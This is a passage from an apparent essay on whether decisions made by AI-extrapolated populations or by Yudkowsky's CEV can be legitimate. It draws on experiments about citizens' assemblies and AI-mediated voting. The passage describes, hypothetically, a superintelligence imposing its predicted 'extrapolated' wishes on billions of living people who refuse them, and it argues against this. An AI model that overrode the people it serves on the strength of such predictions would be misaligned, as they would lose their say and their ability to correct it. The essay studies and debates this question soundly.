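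The researchers varied two things at random. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Before that, there was either no citizens' assembly, an assembly that recommended against the participant's view, or an assembly that took the participant's side and was then overruled. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. The researchers' regression coefficients imply these average scores, with fairness first and acceptance second:

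| Final decision | No assembly | Assembly opposed the participant | Assembly agreed with the participant but lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 and 5.5 | 5.9 and 6.3 | 5.0 and 5.6 |
| Referendum | 6.3 and 6.8 | 6.9 and 7.1 | 6.9 and 7.0 |

Averaged across decisions by politicians and by voters, an assembly whose advice was followed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points, or 37 per cent of a standard deviation, and acceptance by 0.58 points, or 22 per cent. An assembly that was overruled raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. Overruling an assembly thus removed most of its benefit, but did not leave people less satisfied than if it had never met. The researchers had expected participants to mind more when politicians overruled an assembly than when voters did, but the differences were too small to confirm this.

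The middle column most closely resembles being overruled by an extrapolated population, because the decision goes against the participant and she learns that an assembly of informed people like her wanted that result. She accepts it more readily than if no assembly had been consulted, perhaps because she considers the procedure fairer or because the assembly's disagreement makes her less sure of her own opinion. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

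In every version, parliament or the voters had the last word, so the results support assemblies as advisers but don't show how people would react to one that ruled. Holding a referendum had a larger effect than involving any assembly, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2. People who distrusted politicians accounted for most of the assemblies' effect, which suggests that part of an assembly's appeal is that its members are not politicians. The sample had too few people with little education, little interest in politics or right-wing views, and some of these groups might react differently.

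Other evidence on public attitudes is mixed. Germann and colleagues cite Dutch experiments in which people saw decisions as fairer when an assembly had advised on them, whether or not they liked the outcome. In these experiments, though, parliament always followed the assembly's advice. They also cite surveys in Belgium and Northern Ireland that found people divided over choosing decision-makers by lot.

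### Losing to a machine

An extrapolated population would be less familiar than an assembly, and people would learn its wishes from a machine. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested attitudes to machine decisions in an experiment with 572 people, published in 2020. Participants read that politicians, an AI system, or both together would make decisions for the European Union. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the mixed arrangement about the same as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate.

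People may be more open to machines when the alternative is politicians they dislike. In a 2021 survey of 11 countries by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of European respondents supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, but in Britain 69 per cent opposed the idea. The survey did not ask about a machine that claimed to know what the respondents themselves would want.

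*AI and Collective Decisions* comes closer to this, because its system predicted people's political positions from interviews. The researchers randomly assigned 181 American workers to four groups. One group gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system, another saw a display of other people's views and experiences, a third did both and the fourth did neither. All of them voted on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and learned each time that the decision had gone against them.

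The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and fell just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The display placed each person using a language model's prediction of their support for the policy, not a ballot. An extrapolated population has no ballots to show, but its operators could build a similar display and might gain trust from it.

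The display might build less trust among people whose views the machine had modelled. Among participants who had given an interview, it increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. One interviewed participant said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." The same reaction could arise in any system where people are interviewed at length about their lives and values and then outvoted.

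In follow-up interviews, participants wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision, especially when much was at stake. The experiment had no comparison group in which a human official decided, so it cannot show whether AI made anyone less willing to accept defeat.

None of these experiments measures whether people would let a model of themselves vote for them. A survey on that would have to specify whether the model copies a person's present views or improves on them, whether the person can overrule it, and whether its vote counts after they have objected. Someone might let a copy vote on a minor company resolution but refuse to let an improved self vote on abortion. Researchers should also ask people again after the model has voted against their wishes, because people often approve of a procedure before they know the result.

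### Acceptance without a right to decide

The AI experiment also shows why acceptance cannot establish a right to decide. The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the crowd's average support matched the result they had decided to announce. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it, and an opponent saw one that leaned in favour. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but the 0.71 standard deviation rise in trust was for decisions that no group had made. A government could use the same display to win the same trust without gaining any more right to impose its policy.

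Acceptance has practical value because a state that people regard as legitimate needs less force. It can also be evidence about normative legitimacy if people know how the decision was made, can object safely and have seen the alternatives. The more of these conditions an operator removes, the weaker that evidence is.

Public rejection doesn't settle whether a decision is legitimate either. People can reject a decision because they believe a lie about it or because it takes away an unjust privilege, and neither reason makes it illegitimate. A court that protects an unpopular defendant keeps its authority when the public is angry, because it never claimed to carry out the public's wishes.

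An extrapolator predicts that certain people would agree if they knew more or thought longer. If they do learn and think more but still refuse, their refusal is evidence that the prediction was wrong. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that an extrapolation is accurate. She thinks the chance that the public would still reject its result after ten years of open debate is 20 per cent if the extrapolation is accurate and 70 per cent if it is not. If the public does reject it, her confidence should fall to 53 per cent. If the public rejects it again after another ten years, and she treats this as independent evidence, her confidence should fall to 25 per cent.

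Yudkowsky says that one possible explanation for someone disagreeing with CEV is that the extrapolation of humankind is wrong. But he also calls it silly and harmful to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because one would be inventing reasons against a good answer. This assumes the answer is good, which is what the person disputes. If every objection counts as a failure to see what one really wants, nothing living people do could show that the extrapolator had misunderstood them.

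A defender can say that a few decades of rejection prove little, because the prediction concerns people who have thought for centuries. But the further away the predicted agreement is, the less it helps to justify a decision to people who have to live under it now. If they and their children never accept the decision, the extrapolator may still be right about what is good, but it can hardly be said to represent them.

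### The Americans of 1800

Yudkowsky's best answer to this is his example of Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have horrified even most abolitionists, and some would also have complained that federal law had forced a few people's opinions about race on every state. He asks "should the past have a veto over the future?" because he expects any good future to shock the present in this way.

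This is a strong objection to treating horror as proof that something is wrong, but a bad future would horrify people too. If people are equally certain to be shocked by good and bad futures, their shock is no evidence either way, and anyone who wants to overrule them needs another reason to think this particular future is good. Judging it by the values of the people who live in it doesn't help, because the citizens of a country that had kept slavery might approve of their racial laws, just as Americans of 2000 approve of theirs.

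Informed people have also been badly wrong about the direction of progress. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists and reformers supported compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. More than 30 states passed laws allowing it, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld one 8–1. An extrapolator built by confident experts of that time might have predicted that everyone would come to welcome such laws, and classed their victims' horror as backward.

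The comparison also treats Americans of 1800 as if they shared one opinion. According to that year's census, about 17 per cent of them were enslaved. The enslaved did not need two more centuries of moral growth to see that slavery was wrong. Giving them the vote might not have freed them, because they would have lost a simple majority vote. But the right of living people not to be owned justified overruling the slaveholders, and that right would have been just as strong if a forecast had shown that Americans of 2000 still approved of slavery.

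Interracial marriage is the best real case for Yudkowsky's side. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans. A Gallup poll the following year found that 20 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people and 73 per cent disapproved. By 2021, 94 per cent approved. The majority at the time was wrong, the Court overruled it, and the public eventually agreed with the Court. But the judges relied on the couples' rights under a constitutional amendment that elected legislators had adopted a century earlier, not on a prediction that the public would come to agree. They also gave public reasons that opponents could answer. Their decision stopped states from punishing people for their own marriages and did not require anyone to marry someone of another race.

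Yudkowsky offers a useful way to test a rule about overruling people. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake, asks what advice he would give them, and follows it himself. He thinks this supports extrapolating all humankind rather than only people who share the programmers' values. Suppose their machine reported that everyone's extrapolated self wanted a religious state, but billions of living people refused. Almost anyone outside the project would want the programmers to treat that refusal as a reason to stop. By Yudkowsky's test, programmers with more appealing values should do the same.

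The comparison does show that the living should not be able to bind their descendants forever. Americans of 1800 had no right to decide whom Americans of 2000 could marry. But the people of 2000 made and lived under their own laws, whereas CEV could impose the choices of a distant future on people who are alive now and object to them. If each generation could make its own decisions and reverse those of the last, people would be bound neither by their ancestors nor by a forecast of what their descendants will want. Such a rule would still need to protect people whom the present majority might enslave or kill, since they may not live to see the next vote.
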